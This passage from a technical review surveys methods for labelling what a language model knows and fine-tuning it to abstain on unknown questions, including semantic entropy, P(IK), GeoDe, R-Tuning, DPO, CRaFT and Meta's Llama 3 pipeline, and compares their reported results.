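Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to judge whether two answers to a question state the same fact. Using it in existing methods raised the average AUROC to 0.76, from 0.68 for the strongest earlier method, and improved results in 120 of 126 test settings. The encoder learns from graded answers, so it needs reference answers for training, but not for the questions it later scores. Switching between ready-made methods of grouping answers seems to matter less. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared a language model, an implication classifier and an embedding-based method with human groupings, and none was best on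 every measure.

The method's main weakness is that it misses errors the model makes consistently, and better grouping can't fix this. Suppose a model has learned the common belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia and says so ten times out of ten. Its semantic entropy is zero, the same as if it had said "Canberra" ten times. Farquhar and colleagues say their method detects only arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. A developer who used entropy alone for abstention labels would mark the question as known. Training on the model's own answer would then reinforce the mistake, while training on "Canberra" would teach the model a new fact, with the risks Gekhman and colleagues found.

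The reverse error happens when a question has many right answers. In an early test with 200 samples per question, Kadavath and colleagues found that plain entropy became less useful for programming problems as models got larger, because larger models wrote many different programs that all worked.

### Predictors of the model's own correctness

Asking a model whether it knows the answer takes much less compute. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) pairs each question with a second prompt that tells the model to answer "Yes" if it knows the answer and is sure of it, and "No" otherwise. Without further training, such self-reports are not very reliable. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) prompted several open models for their confidence and found that it matched their real success rates poorly, and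 that the match was no better for stronger models.

Another way to measure a model's knowledge is to train it to predict whether it will answer correctly. The main early example is a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question, graded them and added an output to the model for P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the training set contained 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know". The model learned to predict its success rate from the question alone.

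Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. The predictor trained only on trivia scored 0.928 on arithmetic but 0.687 on writing Python functions, 0.624 on GSM8K and 0.606 on guessing the last word of a passage. Adding arithmetic, Python and last-word examples to the training data raised the GSM8K score to 0.752, though the data still had no GSM8K problems.

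A predictor might also learn which questions are hard for any model, which would be of limited use for labels that have to fit one model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues trained predictors for two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data and compared their scores on questions that only one model got right. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions only it got right and 0.408 on questions only the other got right. For the second model, the figures were 0.477 and 0.409. The predictors therefore learned something specific to each model, but the difference was only about 0.06.

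P(IK) also reflects information in the prompt, not just knowledge stored in the model's weights. The large model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. It gave 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. A developer who wants to measure only what is in the weights has to leave helpful text out of the prompt.

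Kapoor and colleagues studied how many graded answers it takes to train a predictor that estimates, from a question and the model's answer, the chance that the answer is right. They trained predictors on between 200 and about 20,000 graded answers and tested them on MMLU questions with the answer options removed. Training on about 1,000 answers was enough to beat simpler methods and worked almost as well as training on 20,000. The gains slowed after about 5,000.

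The kind of training made a bigger difference. A small network trained on the unchanged model's internal activations worked for multiple-choice questions but was much weaker on open-ended ones. Good results on open-ended questions required changing the model itself by training a small set of added weights. Each training run took roughly one to three GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day).

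These predictors transferred between models. One built on Mistral 7B was better at predicting whether LLaMA-2 7B's answers were correct than one built on LLaMA-2 7B itself. This is consistent with the case for model-specific labels, because the predictor still evaluates the answers of the model in question. Kapoor and colleagues also trained predictors on data in which they had replaced the model's answers with wrong ones, so that only the question could help predict the grade. These predictors did surprisingly well, though clearly worse than the originals, which suggests that the originals work partly by recognising difficult topics and partly by evaluating the answer.

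Results conflict on whether predictors beat sampling. Kapoor and colleagues found that sampling ten answers and grouping them was weak at separating right from wrong, while Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy beat a trained predictor, 0.790 to 0.687. The two studies tested different versions of the methods, and neither compared the best version of both. Farquhar and colleagues' predictor used unchanged activations, an approach that Kapoor and colleagues also found weak on open-ended questions. Kapoor and colleagues' sampling method used the probability of one group of answers instead of the entropy over all the groups. Farquhar and colleagues' predictor got worse on kinds of question absent from its training, which gives sampling an advantage when the questions to be labelled are of a new kind.

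### GeoDe

GeoDe, An and colleagues' method, uses a probe of the model's activations to decide which training questions to keep and how to label them. It has four steps.

1. The model answers 10,000 TriviaQA questions, and a grader sorts them into right and wrong.
2. For each question, the developer records the activations of the model's last layer, a long list of numbers x. One version reads them at the end of the question, just before the model starts to answer. The other reads them after the answer.
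3. A logistic regression, σ(w·x + b), learns to predict from x whether the answer was right. It gives each number a weight in w, adds a constant b and converts the total to a probability with the function σ. The points where w·x + b = 0 form a flat dividing plane, with predicted "known" on one side and "unknown" on the other.
4. The developer runs the probe on the remaining 77,000 or so training questions and measures how far each lies from the plane:

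d(x) = (w·x + b) / ‖w‖

GeoDe uses the sign of d as the label and its size as the confidence. It keeps only the 25% of questions farthest from the plane. It pairs those on the known side with their reference answers and those on the unknown side with "I don't know", then fine-tunes the model on these pairs with ordinary supervised training. In the version that reads activations before the answer, labelling a new question takes one pass through the model, which doesn't have to write an answer.

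Questions are discarded because the known and unknown groups overlap heavily near the plane, in what An and colleagues call the "gray zone". When they sorted questions into ten bins by distance from the plane, the probe's AUROC in the nearest bin was below 0.6.

The fine-tuned models received a reliability score from 0 to 100, which is the harmonic mean of two F-scores. The first combines abstention precision and recall, and the second combines selective accuracy with the share of known questions that the model still answers correctly. The invented model in the first section would score 82.8. Training used only TriviaQA, so the other three columns show how well the training transfers. NQ contains questions that people typed into a search engine.

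| Model | Method | TriviaQA | NQ | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | R-Tuning | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Probe labels, nothing discarded | 75.7 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | GeoDe, before the answer | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | GeoDe, after the answer | 76.7 | 63.3 | 69.3 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | R-Tuning | 75.0 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 21.0 |
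| Qwen3 8B | Probe labels, nothing discarded | 73.3 | 59.4 | 58.5 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | GeoDe, before the answer | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | GeoDe, after the answer | 75.6 | 60.0 | 61.6 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | R-Tuning | 74.6 | 54.5 | 71.8 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | GeoDe | 76.9 | 60.2 | 72.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | R-Tuning | 68.7 | 54.1 | 69.9 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | GeoDe | 69.5 | 53.8 | 75.0 | 12.7 |

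The "nothing discarded" rows use the probe that reads activations before the answer. GeoDe beats R-Tuning in every case except the smallest model on NQ, usually by one to six points, although An and colleagues describe the advantage as consistent across all four sets. SimpleQA scores are low because the untrained 8B models get only 6 to 7% of its questions right, so there is little knowledge to preserve.

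Most of the benefit seems to come from discarding questions. Without it, probe labels beat R-Tuning in some comparisons and lose in others. With Qwen3 8B on TriviaQA, training on the farthest quarter of questions scored 77.6, compared with 74.6 for a middle quarter and 73.2 for the nearest quarter. Keeping only the farthest 6.25% lowered the score to 68.1. An and colleagues report these comparisons on the same test sets as the main results, so the choice of 25% may look slightly better than it would on fresh questions.

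In a test where the model also received a passage containing the answer, one version of GeoDe, which reads activations after the answer, cut wrong answers from 28.8% to 9.2%, but right answers also fell, from 71.2% to 55.8%. Distracting text can also mislead the probe. When Qwen3 8B was asked who Anakin Skywalker was, the probe's confidence was 0.983. After the model read a passage about Jake Lloyd, an actor who played him, the confidence fell to 0.591, still above one half, and the model answered "Jake Lloyd". An and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters and no long-form answers.

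A simpler filter, R-Tuning-01, achieves part of the same gain. It samples ten answers per question and keeps only the questions where all ten are right or none are, which also removes the borderline cases. With Qwen3 8B, it scored 76.2 on TriviaQA and 60.0 on NQ. Both scores are below those of the GeoDe version that uses activations from before the answer. Compared with the version that uses activations from after the answer, R-Tuning-01 scored higher on TriviaQA and the same on NQ. It requires ten times as many answers as R-Tuning, but no access to the model's internals.

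## Fine-tuning a model on its own abstention labels

Once a developer has labels that match what the model knows, they must choose a target reply for each training question. For a known question, the target is a correct answer. For an unknown one, the developer can replace the answer with "I don't know", keep the answer and add a warning, or drop the question. This choice affects how many correct answers the model loses as it learns to abstain.

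### R-Tuning

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, described a method that later papers often use as a baseline. It has four steps.

1. The pretrained model answers each training question once. If the correct answer appears in the first few words of its reply, the question goes into the "certain" set. Otherwise it goes into the "uncertain" set.
2. Every question keeps its correct answer. After the answer comes a fixed prompt, "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" The text then ends with "I am sure" for certain questions and "I am unsure" for uncertain ones.
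3. The model trains on these texts for one pass with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models.
4. In use, the model answers first. A program then adds the fixed prompt and the words "I am", and the model completes the sentence.

The loss is

L = −(1/T) × Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where tᵢ is the i-th token (a word or part of a word) and T is the number of tokens. The sum covers the answer and the statement of certainty but not the question.

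Zhang and colleagues call this padding. A padded model always gives an answer, so it abstains only if a program hides the answers it marks as unsure. Padding also trains the model on answers it hasn't already learned. But Gekhman and colleagues saw harm from such training only after many passes through the data, and R-Tuning makes only one.

The alternative is replacement, which swaps each unknown answer for one of 16 phrases such as "It is not known". Zhang and colleagues tested it on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions such as which country a person is a citizen of. After replacement training, LLaMA-13B answered 44% of the questions from the domains it had trained on and got 87% of those right. That is 38 right and 6 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 67 right and 33 wrong after ordinary fine-tuning. Replacement therefore lost about 28 right answers to avoid about 28 wrong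 ones, which is worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong answer matters more than giving a right one. In domains absent from training, it lost only 19 right answers and avoided 51 wrong ones. On MMLU, the smaller LLaMA-7B answered fewer than 10% of the questions in its training subjects after the same kind of training.

Zhang and colleagues preferred padding because it uses all the correct answers and gives every reply a confidence value. They scored it by average precision, which ranks a model's answers from most to least confident. For each right answer, the metric takes the share of answers up to and including that one that are right, then averages those shares. If four ranked answers are right, right, wrong and right, the score is (1 + 1 + 3/4) ÷ 3, or 0.92. If the wrong answer comes first, the score is 0.64. A random ranking scores about the same as the model's accuracy, so a more accurate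 model can score higher without being any better at judging its own answers.

| Model | Training | ParaRel, trained domains | ParaRel, new domains | MMLU, trained subjects | MMLU, new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | Ordinary | 92.89 | 68.42 | 24.19 | 26.08 |
| OpenLLaMA-3B | R-Tuning | 93.23 | 69.41 | 24.96 | 24.75 |
| OpenLLaMA-3B | R-Tuning-U | 93.33 | 71.98 | 24.60 | 25.52 |
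| LLaMA-7B | Ordinary | 93.32 | 78.08 | 58.16 | 66.38 |
| LLaMA-7B | R-Tuning | 93.64 | 74.61 | 59.05 | 68.69 |
| LLaMA-7B | R-Tuning-U | 94.39 | 76.44 | 64.69 | 67.70 |
| LLaMA-13B | Ordinary | 94.00 | 64.12 | 51.93 | 67.38 |
| LLaMA-13B | R-Tuning | 94.44 | 77.30 | 68.87 | 77.41 |
| LLaMA-13B | R-Tuning-U | 95.39 | 80.87 | 66.00 | 72.66 |

These 2023 results are mixed. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in ten of twelve comparisons, and both losses were in new domains. On ParaRel's trained domains, it won by less than half a point. Its large gains all came with LLaMA-13B. Zhang and colleagues conclude that R-Tuning helps larger models more, but ordinary fine-tuning gave LLaMA-13B a lower score than LLaMA-7B in two of the four columns, so the gap grows with model size partly because of a weak baseline.

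R-Tuning-U is a variant that splits the questions without using reference answers. It samples ten answers to each question, computes their entropy, and marks the half of the questions with the highest entropy as unsure. It beat R-Tuning in all six ParaRel comparisons but in only two of six on MMLU. The 50% cutoff is arbitrary, since a model that could answer 90% of the questions would still be trained to express doubt about half of them. R-Tuning-U also trains on the correct answers, so the developer still needs them.

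More surprisingly, training on this uncertainty worked better than measuring it at test time. Zhang and colleagues also took ten answers to each test question from an ordinarily fine-tuned model and used the share that agreed as the model's confidence. R-Tuning-U scored higher than this method in all twelve comparisons, for example 80.87 to 69.12 for LLaMA-13B on new ParaRel domains, without repeated answers at test time. Part of the gain came from more accurate answers.

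### Supervised fine-tuning and preference training

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model one good reply to each question. If the model knows the answer, the loss treats "I don't know" as no worse than any other reply that differs from the target. Preference training can penalise that particular mistake. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each question comes with a chosen reply and a rejected one, and the loss for the pair is

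−log σ(β × [g(chosen) − g(rejected)])

Here g is how much training has raised the log-probability of a reply relative to the starting model. σ is the same function as in GeoDe's probe, and the constant β scales the difference. The loss falls as g for the chosen reply increases relative to g for the rejected one.

Cheng and colleagues compared the two approaches on Llama-2-7b-chat. For DPO, they first fine-tuned the model on half of their labelled questions and then sampled its replies to the other half. They ranked a correct reply above "I don't know" for known questions, and "I don't know" above the model's own wrong answer for unknown ones. They also kept a supervised term for the chosen reply, because with DPO alone the model sometimes failed to reproduce the abstention sentence accurately.

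They tried three other methods. Best-of-ten sampling draws ten replies from the fine-tuned model and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. PPO uses the same reward model for reinforcement learning. The last method pools the labels from every threshold and adds a confidence level to each question, so a user can make the model more or less cautious without retraining it. The figures are percentages of all test questions.

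| Method | TriviaQA: correct answers | TriviaQA: justified abstentions | TriviaQA: total | NQ: correct answers | NQ: justified abstentions | NQ: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.36 | 29.58 | 66.93 | 19.75 | 41.72 | 61.47 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.57 | 46.19 | 74.75 | 15.93 | 53.99 | 69.92 |
| DPO | 39.30 | 38.59 | 77.89 | 20.91 | 45.60 | 66.51 |
| Best-of-ten | 38.37 | 40.59 | 78.96 | 20.55 | 47.40 | 67.95 |
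| PPO | 35.90 | 40.57 | 76.47 | 23.13 | 42.08 | 65.21 |
| Adjustable caution | 27.36 | 48.55 | 75.91 | 15.40 | 56.90 | 72.30 |

The model gave many fewer correct answers after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO recovered them. On TriviaQA, DPO gave 10.7 more correct answers per 100 questions than supervised fine-tuning and 7.6 fewer justified abstentions. On NQ, which was not used to train any of the methods, it gave 5.0 more correct answers and 8.4 fewer justified abstentions, so its combined total was lower. Cheng and colleagues think this is because preference training makes the model more willing to answer. That helps less on NQ, where 25% of questions counted as known under their test, than on TriviaQA, where 45% did.

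DPO may therefore have changed the model's willingness to answer more than its ability to recognise what it knew. The totals also depend on the strict labels, under which an abstention counts as justified even on a question the model got right nine times out of ten.

In their work on honesty, mentioned earlier, Yang and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning but varied the target reply. According to Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, they ask the model each question several times and adjust the target to the share of correct answers. In the version where the model states its confidence, it can learn to give a half-known fact with a warning instead of withholding it. This avoids some over-abstention, but the user still has to decide whether to trust the answer.

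Yang and colleagues summarise results in a single honesty score. Zhu and colleagues criticise this score with an invented example in which two models each answer 30% of questions correctly. The first gets 20% wrong and the second 15%, and both abstain on the rest. The second is more useful, but its honesty score is 0.794, compared with 0.800 for the first. Cheng and colleagues' total also ranks the second model lower, at 0.75 compared with 0.80. That total gives credit for an abstention only if the untrained model didn't know the answer, and the second model abstains on some questions the untrained model knew.

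### Why fine-tuned models abstain too often

Zhu and colleagues blame over-abstention on two kinds of conflict in the labels. The first, "static conflict", arises when the model represents two questions almost identically but their labels are opposite. Suppose a model knows where one minor chemist was born but not where another was. It is trained to answer the question about the first chemist and abstain on the question about the second, but if its representations of the two questions are too similar, it may learn to abstain on both.

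To measure this, they took each question labelled "I don't know", found the known question with the most similar representation in the model's last layer, and counted how often the similarity exceeded a threshold. Such close matches were common even at a cosine similarity of 0.97. They became much rarer when the training set contained only the known questions that the model answered most consistently and the unknown questions it answered least consistently.

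Zhu and colleagues argue that this works because consistency varies smoothly with the model's representation, while correctness can change abruptly. The argument is weak, because the probability of the correct answer also varies smoothly. Only the label changes abruptly, since a threshold gives opposite labels to questions just above and just below it. A simpler explanation is that picking the extremes removes borderline questions, much as An and colleagues' GeoDe does by discarding questions near its dividing plane.

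The second kind, "dynamic conflict", occurs because the developer labels the questions before training, and training then changes what the model can answer. In Zhang and colleagues' ParaRel experiments, LLaMA-13B answered 41.5% of questions from the trained domains correctly before fine-tuning and 66.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. If accuracy on the training questions rose by the same amount, the developer would have labeled at least a quarter of them unknown even though the model could answer them after fine-tuning.

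Zhu and colleagues find these questions through "rehearsal training", in which they briefly fine-tune the model on questions it already answers correctly and consistently, then test it again. On MMLU, 69% of the questions on which LLaMA3-8B-Instruct had scored below 0.5 improved. Random drift would improve about half of them, because the score for a multiple-choice question is the probability of the correct option, which almost always changes a little. On TriviaQA, where the score is the share of right answers in ten attempts, only 12 to 23% improved, depending on the size of the rehearsal set.

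Their remedy, CRaFT, combines the two ideas.

1. Measure how often the model answers each question correctly and how consistent its answers are.
2. Run the rehearsal training and measure again.
3. Label questions above the correctness threshold as known. Of the rest, keep only those whose correctness fell during rehearsal.
4. From the known questions, select the ones with the most consistent answers and keep their correct answers as targets. From the unknown ones, select those with the least consistent answers and use "I don't know".
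5. Fine-tune the original model on this selection.

As a side effect, step 4 tends to drop misconceptions that the model repeats every time, such as Sydney being the capital of Australia, because they are unknown but consistent. The model then gets little practice at abstaining on them.

Zhu and colleagues compare methods with a score that works out as

score = right answers − wrong answers × (r₀ ÷ w₀)

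where r₀ and w₀ are the percentages of right and wrong answers before training. The untrained model scores zero, and so does one that always abstains. In the table, each cell gives the percentages of right and wrong answers, with the score in brackets. "Correctness labels" is Zhu and colleagues' version of R-Tuning, which replaces unknown answers instead of padding them. They trained on MMLU for the first two tests and on TriviaQA for the other two. ARC-c is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

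| Model | Test | Untrained | Ordinary fine-tuning | Correctness labels | CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | MMLU | 45.6 / 52.8 | 46.9 / 53.1 | 44.5 / 39.6 (11.3) | 43.9 / 36.4 (12.5) |
| LLaMA2-7B | ARC-c | 53.9 / 46.0 | 54.5 / 45.5 | 55.8 / 38.1 (11.1) | 54.7 / 35.9 (12.6) |
| LLaMA2-7B | TriviaQA | 54.0 / 46.0 | 48.6 / 44.5 | 41.3 / 18.3 (19.7) | 38.5 / 12.9 (23.3) |
| LLaMA2-7B | NQ | 29.3 / 70.7 | 18.3 / 50.2 | 16.2 / 27.6 (4.7) | 15.8 / 22.4 (6.5) |
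| LLaMA3-8B | MMLU | 66.8 / 33.1 | 69.5 / 30.5 | 63.9 / 21.6 (20.4) | 53.3 / 9.6 (34.0) |
| LLaMA3-8B | ARC-c | 80.6 / 19.5 | 80.3 / 19.7 | 79.4 / 16.2 (12.2) | 74.1 / 12.7 (21.4) |
| LLaMA3-8B | TriviaQA | 66.8 / 33.2 | 55.0 / 38.1 | 45.4 / 13.2 (18.8) | 43.5 / 10.9 (21.5) |
| LLaMA3-8B | NQ | 40.3 / 59.7 | 21.0 / 48.5 | 17.2 / 25.6 (−0.1) | 19.0 / 27.5 (0.4) |

CRaFT has the better score in all eight comparisons, but in seven of them it gives fewer right answers than the method it is meant to improve on, because it abstains more. With LLaMA3-8B on MMLU, it gives 12 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and 11 fewer right ones. That is a good trade under this score, which counts each wrong answer double for that model, but CRaFT does not solve over-abstention. On TriviaQA, leaving out the rehearsal step kept more right answers (45.2% for LLaMA2-7B and 49.1% for LLaMA3-8B) but also produced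 more wrong ones.

Abstention labels do not account for all of the lost answers. Fine-tuning with correctness labels reduced LLaMA3-8B's right answers on TriviaQA from 66.8% to 45.4%, but ordinary fine-tuning, which has no "I don't know" targets, reduced them to 55.0%, more than half of that loss. Zhu and colleagues also used four "I don't know" examples for every answered one in both methods, which encourages caution however well the examples are chosen.

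### Weighting questions by how well the model knows them

CRaFT and GeoDe throw away questions near the boundary. The 2026 paper *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* describes a method that keeps them all and varies how strongly each one affects training. The pretrained model answers each question five times, each time after a different set of three worked examples. A second language model grades the answers, and the share of right ones is the knowledge score, KS. The weight of question i is

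wᵢ = (S × KSᵢ + 1) ÷ (S + 1)

where S is the number of attempts. With five attempts, a question the model always gets right has a weight of 1, and one it never gets right has a weight of 1/6. The weight multiplies the question's whole contribution to the cross-entropy loss.

If all five of the model's answers to a question are wrong, the training target is the correct answer followed by a special token that means "I don't know" (the IDK token). This is a form of padding, but both the correct answer and the IDK token get only one-sixth weight in training. On HaluEval, a set of general-knowledge questions, the model got 48% of questions wrong all five times. Under the formula, those questions have only about 19% of the total weight.

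The paper compares this method with R-Tuning, adapted to use the same IDK token, on Llama 3.2-3B. These are the results per 100 questions, calculated from the published rates, if a program withholds every answer that ends in the token. MedQA contains medical exam questions.

| Test | Method | Right, shown | Wrong, shown | Right, withheld | Wrong, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | R-Tuning | 15.1 | 7.3 | 15.2 | 62.4 |
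| HaluEval | Knowledge-weighted | 26.4 | 30.8 | 3.4 | 39.4 |
| MedQA | R-Tuning | 4.9 | 8.4 | 14.8 | 71.9 |
| MedQA | Knowledge-weighted | 14.5 | 39.9 | 4.0 | 41.6 |
| SciQ | R-Tuning | 35.9 | 9.3 | 28.7 | 26.1 |
| SciQ | Knowledge-weighted | 60.3 | 29.1 | 2.3 | 8.3 |

Knowledge weighting nearly eliminates needless warnings on SciQ and greatly reduces them elsewhere, but it also gives three to five times as many wrong answers without a warning. Which method is better depends on the test and on how much harm an error does. On SciQ, where the model knows most of the answers, correct answers minus wrong answers is 31 for knowledge weighting and 27 for R-Tuning. On HaluEval it is −4 for knowledge weighting and 8 for R-Tuning, and on MedQA it is −25 and −4. The paper's combined measure is higher for knowledge weighting on all three tests, but it subtracts nothing for a wrong answer without a warning.

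Much of the improvement over R-Tuning comes from the stricter labels. R-Tuning flagged 50% of the model's right answers on HaluEval. The stricter labels, which flag only questions the model never answered correctly in five attempts, reduced this to 22% when all questions had equal weight. Adding the weights reduced it to 11%.

Teaching the model to use the token also slightly lowers accuracy, even when flagged answers are still graded as answers. Across the three tests, the Llama model averaged 38.0% correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 39.2% with the weights alone, and 37.0% with both the weights and the token. The pattern was similar for Qwen 2.5-3B, except that using both scored slightly higher than ordinary fine-tuning. The paper tested no larger models.

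The paper also compared adding the token to an answer with replacing the answer with the token. On HaluEval, replacement reduced accuracy from 29.8% to 21.2%, but the 29.8% includes right answers that the model flagged with the token. Excluding flagged answers, adding the token gives 26 right and 31 wrong answers per 100 questions. The paper's combined measure implies that replacement gives 21 right and about 15 wrong. Replacement therefore loses about 5 right answers but avoids about 16 wrong ones, so the case for keeping answers the model flags is weaker than it looks from accuracy alone.

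One clear advantage of placing the token after the answer is that the model can write its answer before judging it. The model flagged 27% of its correct HaluEval answers when the token came first, compared with 11% when it came last.

The warnings did not carry over well to questions that nobody can answer. On SelfAware, the weighted model flagged 42% of the answerable questions but only 16% of the unanswerable ones. Its labels came entirely from failures to recall facts, so it had no examples of unanswerable questions.

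### When the model also has documents

Many systems search for relevant text and give it to the model along with the question. A model that lacks a fact may then find it in the text, so labels based only on its memory would make it abstain too often. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, therefore sort questions by two tests. They sample several answers to check whether the model can answer without any text, and they ask GPT-4o whether the retrieved passages contain the answer. The model should abstain only if both tests fail.

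The counts below are for Llama-2-7B on 11,313 TriviaQA questions. Each group gets its own preference pairs for DPO.

| Model knows the answer | Passages contain it | Questions | Chosen reply | Rejected replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2,225 | Correct answer | "I don't know" |
| Yes | No | 1,109 | Correct answer | Wrong answer given after reading the passages; "I don't know" |
| No | Yes | 4,391 | Correct answer | Wrong answers given with and without the passages; "I don't know" |
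| No | No | 3,588 | "I don't know" | Wrong answers given with and without the passages; the correct answer |

In the last row, even the correct answer is a rejected reply. Sun and colleagues reason that rewarding it would encourage the model to guess without evidence.

The training used 10,000 preference examples and started from models that others had already fine-tuned to cope with irrelevant passages. The training loss adds two terms to DPO, a supervised loss on the chosen reply and a smaller task in which the model predicts the question's group. For the Llama-2-7B model, correct answers plus justified abstentions rose from 46.2% to 64.1% of all questions. The model never abstained before training. Afterwards it abstained on 65% of the questions that neither source could answer, but 38% of its abstentions were on questions that at least one source could answer. The share of answerable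 questions it answered correctly fell from 70.2% to 63.7%. That share fell less for Llama-2-13B, from 71.0% to 67.9%, and rose for Llama-3-8B, from 60.9% to 64.5%.

Using both tests made a large difference. The Llama-2-7B total was 58.9% with labels based only on the passages and 45.8% with labels based only on the model's memory, which was slightly worse than with no abstention training.

With the DPO term removed from the loss, the model abstained far too often and answered only 38.8% of the answerable questions correctly. With the supervised term removed instead, it abstained on just 3.5% of the questions it should have declined. Preference training thus helped the model keep answering questions it knew the answers to, as Cheng and colleagues had found, but the model hardly learned to abstain without examples to imitate.

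### Uncertain claims in long answers

A model may know only twenty of the thirty facts in a biography. If it abstained on the whole question, it would leave out those twenty, so each claim needs its own label. In *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) apply their approach, UNIT, to answers written by people.

They first split each answer into separate claims and estimate how uncertain the model is about each one. For every token in a claim, they look at the alternatives the model considers likely and sort them by meaning:

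uncertainty of a claim = 1 − Π [P(same meaning) ÷ P(same meaning or contradictory)]

The product runs over the tokens of the claim. Suppose a claim gives a city's population, and the model puts a probability of 0.4 on the stated number and 0.6 on other numbers. If it puts a probability of 1 on every other token in the claim, the claim's uncertainty is 0.6. Wu and colleagues mark the most uncertain quarter of all claims in the training set as uncertain. This cutoff is relative, so they would still mark a quarter of the claims even if the model could state every fact in the data correctly.

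One version, UNIT-cut, deletes the uncertain claims and has a language model rewrite what remains as a fluent answer. If nothing remains, the target reply is an apology. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on different mixtures of data and tested them on writing biographies and describing obscure entities. In all 32 comparisons, UNIT-cut led to a higher share of true claims than training on the original answers. When Llama was trained on all of LFRQA, their main training set, 71% of the claims in its biographies were true with UNIT-cut, compared with 50% with the original answers.

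The answers also became less informative. GPT-4o scored their informativeness against a reference model's answers, ignoring whether the claims were true. Llama's score fell in all 16 comparisons and Qwen's in 5 of 16. Some of the gain in truthfulness therefore comes from saying less, at least for Llama.

The other version, UNIT-ref, keeps the full answer and adds a list of the claims that the uncertainty measure marks as uncertain. If it marks more than ten, the answer ends with a general warning instead. Fine-tuning on these answers left truthfulness and informativeness about the same as ordinary fine-tuning. The models also learned to identify the claims the measure would mark, with a balanced accuracy of 57 to 72%, where guessing gives 50%.

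But the lists were almost useless for finding false claims, with a balanced accuracy of only 50.5 to 55.4% in the main comparison. Better training could not have raised this much, because even with the best possible cutoff, the uncertainty measure reached only 57 to 66%. A reader who checked only the listed claims would miss many of the errors.

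## Generating questions from documents and labelling them automatically

The methods described so far start from questions that already have reference answers, such as those in TriviaQA. A developer who wanted to train abstention on tax law or veterinary medicine would need new questions and answers, so it matters how much of the annotation a machine can do.

For abstention training, human annotators can provide questions with reference answers, judge when the model should abstain, and word the abstaining replies.

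The part of this work people are least able to do is judge whether a particular model can answer a question. Three annotators can agree that nobody could answer a question, as they did for SelfAware, but they can't tell by reading a question whether a model has learned a chemist's birthplace. That requires asking the model and grading its answers, which the studies above already did by program. Wording the "I don't know" responses takes little skill, since a handful of stock phrases will do.

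Writing the question and its answer is harder to automate. A language model that writes both from memory can hallucinate the answer, and it can't ask about facts it never learned. Developers therefore give the model a document and have it write questions that the document answers.

### The Llama 3 pipeline

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a pipeline that automates all three parts. Citing Gekhman and colleagues, Meta follows the principle that training after pretraining should teach a model to "know what it knows" and not add new knowledge. The pipeline has six steps, shown here with an invented passage.

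1. Take a passage from the pretraining data: "Anton Wallegger (1821–1889) was an Austrian chemist. Born in Linz, he taught in Graz and in 1858 published a method for purifying nickel salts."
2. Llama 3 reads the passage and writes a factual question: "Where was the chemist Anton Wallegger born?"
3. Llama 3 answers the question several times from memory. Suppose it answers "Vienna", "Graz", "Salzburg", "Vienna" and "Prague".
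4. Llama 3, now acting as a judge with the passage in front of it, marks each answer right or wrong. All five are wrong.
5. Llama 3 also judges whether each answer is informative. All five name a town, so they are. A remark that little is known about Wallegger's early life would not be.
6. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, Llama 3 writes an abstention, such as "I don't know where Anton Wallegger was born". (Meta calls this a refusal.) The question and this reply become a training example.

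Other questions from the same passage could turn out differently.

| Question | Five answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Where was he born? | Vienna, Graz, Salzburg, Vienna, Prague | Abstention |
| Where did he teach? | Graz, five times | Model should answer |
| When did he publish his method? | 1858, 1861, 1858, 1855, 1858 | No rule given |
| What did the method purify? | Five vague remarks about chemistry | No abstention, because the answers are uninformative |

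Meta uses the data to encourage the model to answer only the questions it knows the answer to, but the six steps don't cover how Meta builds the examples in which the model should answer.

The same model answers and judges, but only the judge sees the passage. The judge has to compare two short texts, which is much easier than recalling where Wallegger was born. Access to the passage also lets the pipeline catch mistakes that the model makes every time. If a model always named Sydney as the capital of Australia, a judge with a passage about Canberra would mark every answer wrong, and the model would be trained to abstain on that question.

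Meta gives neither the number of samples nor the threshold for "consistently", and both strongly affect which questions get the abstention label. If every answer has to be wrong and the model is sampled five times, a question it gets right only 20% of the time has a 67% chance of at least one right answer, in which case it wouldn't get the label. Such a rule would keep over-abstention low, but the model could still guess on many questions it hardly knows.

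Llama 3 also comes in three sizes, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and Meta doesn't specify in its description which of them answered the questions. If the largest model's answers decided the labels for all three, the two smaller models would be training on labels that may not match what they can answer themselves.

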